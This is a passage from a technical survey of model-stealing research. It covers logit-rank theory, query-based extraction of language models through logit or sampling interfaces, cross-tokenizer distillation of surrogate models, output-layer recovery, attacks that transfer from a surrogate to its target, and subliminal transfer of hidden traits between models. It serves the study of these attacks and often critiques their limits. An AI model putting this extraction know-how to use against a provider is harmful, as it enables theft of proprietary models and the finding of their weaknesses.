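Suppose a model's vocabulary contains only "yes" and "no". The table gives the centred logit of "yes" for four histories and three futures. The centred logit of "no" is always the negative of that value, so the table omits it.

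| History | Empty future | Future "yes" | Future "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prompt 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Prompt 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The third row is twice the first plus the second, and the fourth is the first minus the second, so the matrix has rank two. If the rank stays at two however many futures we add, anyone who knows the coefficients 2 and 1 can work out how the model would continue prompt 3 followed by any future, by sending only prompts 1 and 2 followed by that future.

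The low rank of single next-token logits doesn't guarantee any of this. In a model with a two-token vocabulary, the columns for the empty future always have rank one, because the two centred logits sum to zero. But the logits after each complete text could still be arbitrary. Cutting all 20-token texts in half gives 1,024 histories and 1,024 futures, and the rank could be as high as 1,024.

A model has logit rank $d$ if no choice of histories and futures gives a matrix of rank above $d$. Golowich and colleagues proved that for texts of a fixed length this is equivalent to a very simple kind of recurrent model. That model keeps a state $x$ of $d$ numbers, draws token $z_t$ from $\operatorname{softmax}(B_t x_{t-1})$, and updates the state by a matrix that depends on the token and its position:

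$$x_t = A_{z_t,t}\, x_{t-1}$$

A transformer of logit rank $d$ would therefore behave exactly like this model, however complicated its internal calculations were. A real model's logit matrix is only approximately low-rank, which means that it differs only slightly, on average, from some matrix whose rank $d$ is much smaller than the number of rows.

### Measurements on five open models

The October experiments covered OLMo at 1 and 7 billion parameters, Llama and Gemma models of about 1 billion, and Mamba at 1.4 billion. Mamba matters most for the question of architecture because it is the only one that isn't a transformer. It is a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the text forward and doesn't use attention.

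Golowich and colleagues cut about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from separate Wikipedia passages. A matrix including every token would have had around $10^{13}$ entries, so they kept only the 50 tokens most likely to follow each future. Keeping 200 tokens, or a random 50, gave similar results on smaller matrices. So did replacing Wikipedia with scientific papers, code, mathematics or general web text, at least for the smaller OLMo model.

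The first of their two measures of rank was how quickly the singular values shrink. The $i$-th value was roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ slightly above 1/2 for most of the matrices and 0.536 for the larger OLMo model. When $\alpha$ is above 1/2, a fixed rank achieves a given relative error however large the matrix grows, while below 1/2 the necessary rank grows in proportion to the matrix.

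The second measure was the average KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and those implied by the low-rank approximation. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The average fell steadily as the rank rose from 5 to 500, and the curve hardly changed when the researchers used a matrix with a sixteenth of the entries. They take this as a sign that the pattern would hold in matrices far too large to compute.

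That extrapolation is the weakest part of the evidence. The exponents are only just above the threshold, and the researchers note in their appendix that these values tend to fall slightly as the matrices grow. The fixed rank may also need to be enormous. With $\alpha = 0.536$, the error in a very large matrix is proportional to $r^{-0.036}$, where $r$ is the rank, so halving the error would take over 200 million times the rank.

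Training seems to create the structure, because an untrained copy of the smaller OLMo model had an exponent of about 0.374, below the threshold, and the low-rank pattern appeared early in training. The structure may also come partly from the text itself. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) reports that a low-rank logit matrix fits a sample of next-token frequencies in natural text much better than the trained models do. That result covers only single next tokens and may not hold for larger samples.

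The trained models also share much of the structure. If one history's row is close to a combination of other rows in one model, a similar relationship tends to hold in the others. Golowich and colleagues found far more overlap than chance between every pair of trained models, including those that paired Mamba with a transformer. In the smaller OLMo model, many of the relationships still held when the researchers shuffled all the tokens in the futures into nonsense.

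### Predicting a reply from other prompts

If a target prompt's row is a combination of other prompts' rows, it should be possible to generate a reply to the target from the model's responses to those other prompts. Golowich and colleagues tried this on the smaller OLMo model with 40,000 other histories. For each new token, their procedure appends the reply so far to each history, collects the logits, combines them using fixed coefficients, and samples a token from the result.

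They generated five 15-token continuations for each of 50 Wikipedia prompts. Their next-token probabilities were closer to the model's own than those of all three baselines: an earlier checkpoint of the same model, the same model restricted to the last five tokens of context, and their procedure with coefficients chosen from next-token logits alone. This last baseline did well on the first token but poorly on later ones, which supports the view that longer futures carry extra information.

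A harder version shuffled the tokens of all 40,000 histories, so the model received only nonsense. The predictions became less accurate but still beat the baselines. One target prompt described a radio station in Stuart, Oklahoma, and two of the continuations mentioned Tulsa, which is also in Oklahoma.

This is less useful to an attacker than it sounds. To find the coefficients, the researchers first queried the model with the target prompt itself followed by each of 10,000 futures. They expect that an attacker could calculate the coefficients on a different model instead, because the models share so much structure, but they did not test this. Generating each token also takes 40,000 queries, compared with one for an ordinary request.

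### Why choosing the prompts helps

Researchers widely believe that learning a low-rank model only from text it produces is intractable in the worst case, because even a model of logit rank two can encode the noisy parity problem.

Suppose a model writes 100 random bits and then one more. The last bit shows whether a secret subset of the 100 contains an odd number of ones, except that the model sometimes flips it. Linear algebra would reveal the subset from a modest number of samples if the model never flipped the last bit, but no efficient method is known for finding it when some are flipped.

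Someone who can choose the first 100 bits has a much easier task. They send a string with a single 1 and look at the probabilities for the last bit. If an odd count is more likely, the position of the 1 belongs to the subset. They can recover the whole subset with 100 such queries, one for each position.

In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, Liu and Moitra (2024) had already used queries to get around this obstacle for a different class of models. They assumed that the matrix of probabilities $\Pr(f \mid h)$, rather than of their logarithms, had rank at most $S$. This class includes every hidden Markov model (an early type of language model) with $S$ hidden states. The attacker sends a history and receives a randomly drawn continuation, but no logits or probabilities.

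They proved that an attacker can learn any such model to within total variation distance $\eta$, with probability at least $1 - \eta$. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to any set of texts. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in $S$, the vocabulary size, the text length and $1/\eta$. Earlier work by Kakade and colleagues required an extra condition that many low-rank models do not meet.

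Liu and Moitra assume a realistic form of access, but their assumption about rank doesn't fit modern language models. Consider a model that reads 20 bits and repeats them with occasional errors. Each of the roughly one million possible inputs leads to a different likely continuation, so the probability matrix has a rank of about one million, but the logit matrix has a rank of only about 20 because each output bit's logit depends on one input bit. Golowich and colleagues similarly say in the December paper that, in real models, long continuations that are likely after one history are almost impossible after another, so the rows of the probability matrix barely overlap.

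### The theorem

The October paper contained a proof for models whose logit rank is exactly $d$. The December theorem allows for approximation, requiring that for each place where a text can be cut, some rank-$d$ matrix differs from the true centred logits by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{avg}}$ on average. The average is over histories and futures drawn from the model's own text, with a random token at the end of each. The matrix's entries must also be bounded, but the bound only slightly affects the resources required.

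The attacker has a logit oracle, which accepts any sequence of tokens and returns the log-probability of every possible next token. For texts of length $T$, the theorem guarantees with high probability a copy within total variation distance $\varepsilon^*$ of the target, provided that, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\varepsilon^* \ge \left(T^{31}\, d^{9.5}\, |\Sigma|^4\, \varepsilon_{\text{avg}}\right)^{1/9}$$

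The number of queries is at most about

$$\frac{T^{13}\, d^4\, |\Sigma|^4}{(\varepsilon^*)^4}$$

and the running time is polynomial in that number. The calculation in the proof gives $|\Sigma|$ instead of $|\Sigma|^4$ in the query bound.

The algorithm starts with a small set of test futures. It samples histories from the target and picks a few whose logits on those futures can be combined to reproduce the others'. It then samples fresh text and checks whether the same combinations still predict the right logits. If they fail on a new future, the algorithm adds that future to the set and starts again. Each failure exposes a direction that the earlier futures missed, so in a space of $d$ dimensions there can be at most $d$ failures at each position, up to logarithmic factors.

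To generate text, the copy solves a linear program at each token to find the coefficients for all positions so far at once. Updating them one position at a time would let errors compound as the text grows. The copy consists of stored logits and a procedure for combining them, and it reproduces the target's behaviour without recovering any of its weights.

The theorem does not require the vocabulary to be larger than the hidden dimension, so in principle it covers byte-level models, which are immune to the output-layer attack. The experiments did not include any byte-level models.

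### How far the theorem is from an attack

No model measured so far comes close to meeting the theorem's condition on approximation error. The guarantee is meaningful only if $\varepsilon_{\text{avg}}$ is below $d^{-9.5}$, even ignoring the text length and the vocabulary. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that Golowich and colleagues measured, the error fell roughly as $d^{-0.1}$. At rank $d = 500$, $d^{-9.5}$ is about $10^{-26}$ and $d^{-0.1}$ is about 0.5. Raising the rank widens the gap, because the permitted error shrinks much faster than the measured error. Golowich and colleagues ask whether a better algorithm could avoid the dependence on $d$ altogether.

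The bound on queries is also extremely large. For texts of 100 tokens, a rank of 500, a vocabulary of 50,000 and a target distance of 0.1, even the smaller version of the bound is about $10^{45}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is an upper limit, and a practical algorithm might need far fewer queries. Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, and obtained a rank-4,000 copy that writes readable but odd sentences, such as one in which a baby bear "soundly looked down the newspaper". This shows that the idea can work at a very small scale, but the result is still far from copying a commercial model.

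A copy that is close to the target in total variation distance might still perform poorly on the particular tasks an attacker cares about. The distance compares the text the two models generate without a prompt. If a prompt would almost never occur in the target's unprompted text, the copy could answer it badly with hardly any effect on the distance.

The leading commercial interfaces no longer provide a logit oracle. Small errors in the logits have little effect on the attack, so an attacker could estimate them by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often each token comes back. But rare tokens take a great many replies to measure. If centred logits range between −10 and 10, the bound for a vocabulary of 50,000 is over 20 trillion replies per prompt, before allowing for precision. If the provider lets users set the temperature high enough, the probabilities flatten and the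 overhead falls to a polynomial factor.

Golowich and colleagues leave open whether sampled tokens alone could be enough without this exponential scaling. A sufficiently accurate algorithm would also solve what appears to be an open problem in learning theory, how to learn a certain class of yes-or-no functions from queries, so a proof may be hard to find.

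## Training a surrogate across different architectures

Distillation has no guarantee like the one Golowich and colleagues proved, but it needs far fewer queries and already works on large models. The attacker chooses the surrogate, usually an openly released model, so its size, internal design and tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) may differ from the target's. How much trouble these differences cause depends mainly on whether the attacker trains on the target's text or on its probabilities.

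### Two training signals

To train on text, the attacker adjusts the surrogate to make the target's reply $y$ to each prompt $x$ more likely. This means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\sum_i \log p_S(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $p_S$ is the surrogate's probability for a token, $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the reply and $y_{<i}$ is everything before it. The surrogate's own tokenizer can split the reply, so this works between any two models that read and write text.

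To train on probabilities, the attacker compares the two models' predictions for every possible next token, usually by KL divergence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prob}} = \sum_i \sum_{t \in \mathcal{V}} p_T(t \mid x, y_{<i}) \log \frac{p_T(t \mid x, y_{<i})}{p_S(t \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $p_T$ is the target's probability and $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary. Suppose the target would continue a sentence with "big" 60% of the time, "large" 30% and "huge" 10%. One reply contains only one of these words, while the probabilities show all three and how likely each one is. But the inner sum requires both models to have the same vocabulary, and the outer sum requires token $i$ to fall at the same place in the text for both.

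Most research on removing these assumptions studies how to train one model (the student) on signals from another (the teacher), without considering attacks. The teachers have published weights, so researchers can read every probability. An attacker working through a restricted interface would usually do worse.

### One word, two tokenizers

Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues (2026), in *X-Token*, give the example of a student with a single token for "Hundreds" and a teacher that splits the word into "Hund" and "reds". Suppose the teacher gives "Hund" a probability of 0.6 and then "reds" 0.9, while the student gives "Hundreds" 0.4.

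The teacher's vocabulary has no entry for "Hundreds", so the student's 0.4 has no direct counterpart. Matching it to the 0.6 for "Hund" would be wrong, because part of that 0.6 belongs to other words with the same beginning, such as the surname Hundley. The positions also stop lining up, because the teacher makes its second prediction partway through a word the student has already finished. Both models assign a probability to the whole word, 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for the teacher and 0.4 for the student. But this allows them to be compared only on that word's probability, whereas a shared tokenizer would allow a comparison over the whole vocabulary.

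Token mismatches are less common in running text than in the models' vocabularies. *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied three teacher-student pairs whose shared tokens made up 39% to 65% of their combined vocabularies. In text the students wrote during training, 86% to 97% of tokens aligned one to one with a teacher token. The pair with the least vocabulary in common, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi, had the best alignment. At the aligned positions, nearly all of both models' probability fell on tokens they shared.

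Models in the same family don't always share a tokenizer either. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) reports that the vocabularies of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, successive generations of Alibaba's models, overlap by only 49%. Overlap also depends heavily on the student model. *CSD* (2026) reports that the tokens shared with its teachers cover 80% to 85% of a Llama student's vocabulary but only 36% to 50% of a Gemma student's.

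### Comparing probabilities across vocabularies

The crudest way to compare two vocabularies is to ignore what the tokens are. Universal logit distillation (ULD), which Boizard and colleagues introduced, sorts each model's probabilities from largest to smallest and compares them rank by rank:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ULD}} = \sum_r \left| p_T^{(r)} - p_S^{(r)} \right|$$

Here $p^{(r)}$ is a model's $r$-th largest probability. The student learns how confident to be but not which token to be confident in. If the teacher gives "yes" 0.8 and "no" 0.2, and the student gives "no" 0.8 and "yes" 0.2, the loss is zero. Boizard and colleagues' method therefore also needs ordinary text training, from which the student learns which tokens are right.

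Hugging Face's GOLD method uses KL divergence for tokens with identical text in both vocabularies and compares the rest by probability rank. This can fail badly when the unmatched tokens matter. Llama 3 has single tokens for 1,100 two- and three-digit numbers, while Qwen3 splits numbers into single digits, so "201" becomes "2", "0", "1". Sreenivas and colleagues show that GOLD then compares Llama's number tokens with unrelated tokens of similar rank, while its KL term pushes the numbers' probabilities down.

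Approximate likelihood matching (ALM) uses the probability of a whole stretch of text, as in the "Hundreds" example. Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti (2025), in *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching*, find stretches that begin and end at token boundaries in both models. They multiply the token probabilities within each stretch $c$ and treat every other possible text as a single alternative. With KL divergence, and leaving out a temperature setting, the loss is

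$$\sum_c \left[ p_T(c) \log \frac{p_T(c)}{p_S(c)} + \bigl(1 - p_T(c)\bigr) \log \frac{1 - p_T(c)}{1 - p_S(c)} \right]$$

For "Hundreds", with probabilities of 0.54 and 0.4, this comes to about 0.04. It would be zero only if the two probabilities were equal.

The comparison is approximate partly because the way a tokenizer splits text reveals information about what comes next. If a tokenizer has a token for "World" but the text so far ends in the token "Worl", the next letter can't be "d", because the tokenizer would then have used the longer token. A model with a different tokenizer may not have this information. Minixhofer and colleagues reduce the problem by also including the probability that the next token starts with a space or another character that marks a boundary.

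Other methods translate one model's probabilities into the other's vocabulary. Sreenivas and colleagues give each student token a set of weights over teacher tokens. A student's "201" counts about 90% towards the teacher's "2", 9% towards "0" and 1% towards "1", because the teacher has to predict "2" first. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization*, translate in the opposite direction. They assign each teacher token's probability to the longest student token that it starts with. If the teacher had single tokens for "Hundred" and "Hundreds" and the student's longest match for both was "Hund", the student would learn to give "Hund" the sum of the two probabilities. Where one student token covers several teacher tokens, they multiply the probabilities the teacher gives to each of those tokens in turn. They calculate that the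 translation is exact at more than 99% of positions, assuming the student always uses the longest token available.

Even with an exact translation between tokenizers, the student can learn the wrong thing. Tokenizers differ in how they group the spaces that indent code. When Wang and colleagues distilled GLM-Z1-9B, a Chinese open-weight model, into a small Qwen model, the student learned the teacher's way of grouping spaces as if it were a preference about indentation. The share of its programs that passed their tests fell from 49% to 9%, while its performance in mathematics was unaffected. Leaving out positions that contained only spaces or tabs prevented the drop.

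These methods differ greatly in what an attacker would need from the interface:

| Method | What it compares | What it needs from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Text training | The reply itself | Text |
| ALM | The probability of a stretch of text | Log-probabilities of the tokens in that text |
| ULD and GOLD | Probabilities by rank, or partly by rank | Most of the distribution |
| X-Token | Student probabilities translated for the teacher | The 8,192 likeliest tokens |
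| Byte-prefix marginalisation | Teacher probabilities translated for the student | The full distribution |

OpenAI's interface returns at most 20 log-probabilities per position, and only for some models. Of the probability methods here, ALM is the easiest to adapt to such an interface, although its boundary correction needs probabilities for many more than 20 tokens.

Short lists of tokens may still provide much of the training signal. Hou and colleagues trained students on only 16 tokens per position, chosen from the vocabulary both models shared as those to which the student assigned the highest probability. This kept at least 96% of the improvement from using the whole shared vocabulary. A list of the teacher's 20 likeliest tokens would contain at least as much of the teacher's probability, but Hou and colleagues didn't train students on such a list.

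Byte-level models avoid the vocabulary problem. As *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries* (2026) points out, two such models predict the same 256 values, so their next-byte predictions can be compared exactly. In *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface*, Singh, Wu and colleagues (2026) add a component that predicts bytes to ordinary models, which brings them closer to this. A provider that switched to a byte-level model to block output-layer recovery could therefore make distillation easier if it exposed the byte probabilities.

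### What a different tokenizer costs

Minixhofer and colleagues isolated the effect of the tokenizer by distilling a model into a copy of itself that used a different tokenizer. They averaged the scores on seven benchmarks.

| Model | Original tokenizer | Qwen2 tokenizer, text training | Qwen2 tokenizer, ALM | Bytes, ALM plus text training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.0 | 51.6 | 55.1 | 51.3 |
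| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.3 | 55.7 | 58.6 | 53.5 |

With ALM, switching to another ordinary tokenizer lowered Gemma's score by 2.9 points and Llama's by 0.7, while switching to bytes lowered each by about 6. An attacker copying a closed model shouldn't expect such small losses, because these students started with their teachers' weights.

Sreenivas and colleagues tested a setup closer to an attacker's. They trained Llama 3.2 1B with several teachers, one of which shared its tokenizer, and averaged the student's scores on five benchmarks. Without further training, the student averaged 33.96.

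| Teacher | Teacher's score | Method | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Continued text training | 36.63 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (shared tokenizer) | 46.93 | KL divergence | 38.40 |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.42 | GOLD | 35.03 |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.42 | ULD | 36.77 |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.42 | X-Token | 38.85 |
| Phi-4-mini | 63.70 | ULD | 38.31 |
| Phi-4-mini | 63.70 | GOLD | 38.66 |
| Phi-4-mini | 63.70 | X-Token | 39.18 |

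Compared with the shared tokenizer, the results range from 3.4 points lower to 0.8 points higher. The Qwen and Phi teachers were far stronger than the Llama teacher, so the gains don't show that using a different tokenizer is harmless. The student closed 34% of the gap to its Llama teacher, but only 15% to Qwen and 18% to Phi, even with the best method. A fair test would need two equally capable teachers that differed only in their tokenizers.

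Whether GOLD helped or harmed the student's arithmetic seems to have depended on how the teacher's tokenizer splits numbers. With Qwen as the teacher, the student scored 2.56% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 10.25% after training on text without a teacher. With Phi-4-mini, whose tokenizer keeps Llama's multi-digit numbers whole, the student scored 16.50%.

Using more of the mismatched text doesn't always help. Hou and colleagues first trained only on positions where the tokens lined up one to one, then added a loss for the remaining stretches. The added loss lowered average accuracy by 0.27 to 1.20 points in all 18 settings they tried. Training on the aligned positions alone beat ULD, GOLD and two other methods on average for all three pairs of models. Wang and colleagues did gain by translating the full distribution, but the two findings are compatible, because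 Hou and colleagues' added loss matched one number per stretch and neither group tested the other's method.

### Text training compared with probabilities

An attacker who sees only text needs to know how much the missing probabilities would have added. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B with three larger teachers and tested it on six mathematics and programming benchmarks, on which it had averaged 24.7% before training.

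| Teacher | Teacher's score | Trained on its replies | ULD | GOLD | Byte-prefix marginalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.4 | 33.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 39.0 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 63.0 | 34.9 | 34.2 | 33.0 | 41.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 65.4 | 26.4 | 32.8 | 27.5 | 38.7 |

Across the three teachers, text training closed 21%, 27% and 4% of the gap between student and teacher, while byte-prefix marginalisation closed 34%, 44% and 34%. But text training beat both ULD and GOLD, which also use the teacher's probabilities, with two of the three teachers, so access to probabilities helped little without a good method for using them.

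The comparison also changes both who writes the replies and what the teacher provides. In text training, the student learned from the teacher's replies. In the other methods, known as on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own replies and the teacher supplied probabilities for each token. The student therefore got feedback on its own mistakes, and part of the advantage may come from this rather than from the probabilities.

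On-policy distillation is also much harder through a closed interface. The attacker needs the target's predictions partway through a reply that the surrogate wrote, which requires log-probabilities and response prefill, or something like it. The leading providers have restricted both. Unless the interface can score a whole supplied text at once, the attacker also needs one query per token. Wang and colleagues used 20,000 prompts and trained on each twice. At one query per token, an attacker doing the same would need about 200 million queries if replies averaged 5,000 tokens.

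Text training also compares well with other methods in a narrower test on mathematics. Minixhofer and colleagues distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, specialised in mathematics, into Gemma 2 2B. With text training alone, the student averaged 51.7% across two benchmarks, and adding ALM raised this to 53.3%. Two older methods for distilling between models with different tokenizers scored below text training. The experiment used text from the teacher's training dataset, so it doesn't measure what an attacker could learn from the teacher's own replies.

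An attacker can make a capable surrogate worse by training it on a poor signal. In *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025), Gemma 2 2B's score on GSM8K fell from 52.3% to 47.9% after text training, and to 47.1% after Universal Logit Distillation (ULD) from a Qwen mathematics model that scored 88.4%.

### Gaps in size, strength and family

A stronger teacher doesn't reliably produce a stronger student. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GLM-Z1-9B was the weakest of the three teachers but produced the best student. Qwen3-32B was the strongest and belonged to the same family as the student, yet its student came second. Sreenivas and colleagues likewise got a slightly better Llama student from Phi-4-mini than from the stronger Qwen3 4B. When they added Qwen as a second teacher alongside Phi, the student's average fell from 39.18 to 38.49. Adding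 the much weaker Llama 3B instead raised the average to 40.48, perhaps because Llama contributed different strengths.

Researchers call the possible harm from an overly strong teacher the capacity gap. A small student may be unable to reproduce the teacher's predictions, and training it to do so may use up capacity that it needs for simpler improvements. None of these experiments isolates that effect, because the teachers also differ in tokenizer, training and style. MiniMax-M2.7, for example, often wrote until it reached the length limit. On one mathematics contest, this happened in 55% of its replies and over 60% of its students' replies, which may help explain why training on MiniMax's text added only 1.7 points.

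A student much smaller than its teacher can still gain a lot. Qwen3.5-2B improved by 14 to 17 points with the best method, although one of its teachers was 16 times larger. Hou and colleagues found that their 16-token method still outperformed other methods when the teacher had 235 billion parameters and the student had 8 billion. For an attacker, a large size gap limits how close the surrogate can get to the target more than whether the surrogate improves.

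### Joining output-layer recovery to distillation

Some attackers might try to make distillation easier by first recovering the target's output layer. Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025), in *Clone What You Can't Steal*, did this with distilGPT-2, a public model with six layers and 81 million parameters. They collected logits with fewer than 10,000 queries and recovered the output layer by singular value decomposition. They built it into surrogates with four to eight layers, froze it, and trained the rest of each surrogate on Wikipedia passages.

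Their loss combines the two training signals:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tau^2\, \mathrm{KL}(s_T \,\|\, s_S) + 0.1 \cdot \mathrm{CE}(z_S, y)$$

Here $s_T$ and $s_S$ are the target's and surrogate's probabilities, computed after dividing their logits by a temperature $\tau$, which makes unlikely tokens count for more. The second term rewards the surrogate, whose logits are $z_S$, for predicting the actual next token $y$ in the Wikipedia passage.

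Gharami and colleagues report that the six-layer surrogate matched 97.6% of the target's "hidden-state geometry", while perplexity rose by only 7.31%. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

The small rise in perplexity, from 1,826 for the target to 1,959 for the surrogate, is hard to interpret because the target performed so badly. Working models of this size typically score in the tens on Wikipedia text, so the researchers probably ran or evaluated the target incorrectly. Matching a model that barely predicts the text is weak evidence that the method could copy one that predicts it well. The reported KL divergence between the two models, 15.66, is also very large if it is an average per token, but the paper doesn't specify whether it is, or whether it includes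 the temperature factor.

The 97.6% figure is a cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It was between 97.3% and 97.65% for all five surrogates, so halving the number of layers from eight to four hardly changed it. Two vectors can have a high cosine similarity just because they share one large entry. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 98%, although their second entries are opposite. Gharami and colleagues give no score for an untrained surrogate, so it is unclear how much training raised the similarity.

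The attack recovers the output layer only up to an unknown matrix $G$, so even a perfect copy built on the recovered layer would have hidden states equal to $G^{-1}$ times the target's. These could point in quite different directions from the target's hidden states. The paper describes no correction for this, so the figure doesn't reliably measure how similar the two models are internally.

Gharami and colleagues compare only surrogates of different depths. They don't include one trained without the recovered layer, which is the most important omission for judging the value of combining attacks. It is therefore unclear from their results whether the recovered layer helped the surrogate, made no difference or made it worse.

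The design also restricts the attacker to surrogates with the target's vocabulary and width, because a frozen copy of the target's output layer works only in those. The attack therefore avoids the problem of mismatched tokenizers but doesn't solve it. It also assumes access to unrounded logits for more tokens than the target's width, which means at least 769 for distilGPT-2. The evidence supports only the narrow claim that the surrogate's depth can vary between four and eight layers without much effect on these scores, not the paper's conclusion that an attacker can copy a "production-grade LLM" in this way.

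### Same accuracy, different weaknesses

Earlier work on text classifiers shows the effect of changing architecture more clearly. Krishna and colleagues (2020) showed that attackers could imitate services built on BERT, an early language model that Google had released publicly. *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (He, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) then tested whether the copies also shared the target's weaknesses.

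A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, such as positive and negative, so the probabilities from two models can be compared directly even if their tokenizers differ. He et al. trained surrogates on the target's probabilities for each label. They then found small typing errors that changed each surrogate's answer and tried the same errors on the target. The results below are for sorting news stories into four topics.

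| Target | Surrogate | Surrogate's accuracy | Altered texts that fooled the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 90.7% | 37.2% |
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 91.0% | 59.3% |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | BERT-base | 89.5% | 36.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | BERT-base | 89.7% | 27.7% |
| XLNet-base | BERT-base | 89.3% | 34.4% |
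| XLNet-large | BERT-base | 89.7% | 32.7% |

The surrogates' accuracy varied by less than two points, but the success rate of the altered texts varied by more than 30 points. An attacker looking for the target's weaknesses therefore has good reason to use a surrogate with the same architecture.

The low figures for RoBERTa and XLNet don't prove this by themselves, because those targets may cope better with typing errors. The BERT results are better evidence because they compare different surrogates against the same target. Against BERT-base, replacing a BERT-base surrogate with BERT-large reduced the success rate by about 10 points. Against BERT-large, replacing a BERT-large surrogate with BERT-base reduced it by almost 17 points.

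Removing the probabilities had a similar effect. When the BERT-base target returned only its chosen label, the surrogate's accuracy fell by half a percentage point, to 90.0%, but the success rate of the altered texts fell from 47.5% to 33.0%. The probabilities therefore improved fidelity much more than accuracy. These were small models choosing among a few possible answers, so the same proportions may not hold for models that write long replies.

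The advantage of matched models may come from shared starting weights rather than shared architecture. He and colleagues started both target and surrogate from publicly released pretrained models, so a BERT-base surrogate of a BERT-base target had the same starting weights as well as the same design. Their experiments can't show which of the two mattered.

### Signals that depend on shared weights

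Research on subliminal learning suggests that shared weights can matter a great deal. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it write something unrelated, such as sequences of numbers. They then trained a student model on the numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the student sometimes acquired the trait and named cats when asked about its favourite animal.

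Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model, the pretrained model from which both started. A simplified version of their argument shows why. Suppose both models start with weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change $\Delta$. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's outputs on some set of prompts respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One step of training the student to reduce the squared difference changes its weights by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

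$$\Delta^\top (\eta J^\top J \Delta) = \eta\, \| J\Delta \|^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and moves towards it whenever that change affects the outputs. This holds for prompts on any topic, because $J$ can describe the responses to any prompts. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, and its outputs also differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to the trait, so the inequality no longer follows. The calculation covers one small step with fully visible outputs. Training on sampled text for many steps does not meet these conditions, which may be why the trait passes to the student only some of the time.

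In a distillation attack, a surrogate from any family can learn a method that the target's replies state, such as the steps in a worked solution to an equation, provided it is capable enough. A trait that the text never expresses probably won't pass to a surrogate with a different base model. An attacker copying a closed model usually has no access to its base, so the copy should acquire the skills shown in the replies more reliably than the target's hidden quirks. If the target is a customised version of an open model, the attacker can start from the same weights, and hidden traits may also transfer. Some companies also let customers pay to fine-tune closed models, which would give an attacker a matching base without revealing its weights.

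Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and colleagues later showed it in Gemma 3 4B.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* challenges how general subliminal learning is. LoRA reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by keeping the original weights fixed and training small matrices added to them. If the effect depends on LoRA, as the title claims, a shared base model wouldn't be enough to transfer hidden traits, and a surrogate trained by updating all its weights might not inherit them even from a closely related target. The paper focuses on open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains models, so it's unclear whether the same explanation applies to the GPT results.

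## What a surrogate learns beyond the task it was trained on

An attacker can train a surrogate only on the prompts they collect, and a large model can answer far more prompts than anyone can collect. Two surrogates could therefore match the target perfectly on the collected prompts and still give different answers to all others. Their behaviour on those other prompts depends heavily on their training before the attack.

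Suppose an attacker trains a surrogate on a target's answers to 10,000 cooking questions. If the target always opens with a short summary, the surrogate will probably do the same when answering tax questions. But the cooking answers contain no tax law, so the content of the surrogate's tax answers still comes from its base model and will be no more accurate than before.

### Broad and narrow imitation of ChatGPT

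In early 2023 several groups trained open models on ChatGPT's replies and claimed to have nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training LLaMA models on two kinds of ChatGPT output. The broad set contained tens of thousands of conversations and answers that were already public. The narrow set contained about 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT generated in the style of Natural Questions, a benchmark about facts in Wikipedia. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

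| Base model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After narrow imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Narrow imitation closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger model and ChatGPT, while broad imitation made both models worse. Broad imitation also did not improve scores on exam questions or programming problems, however much imitation data the researchers used.

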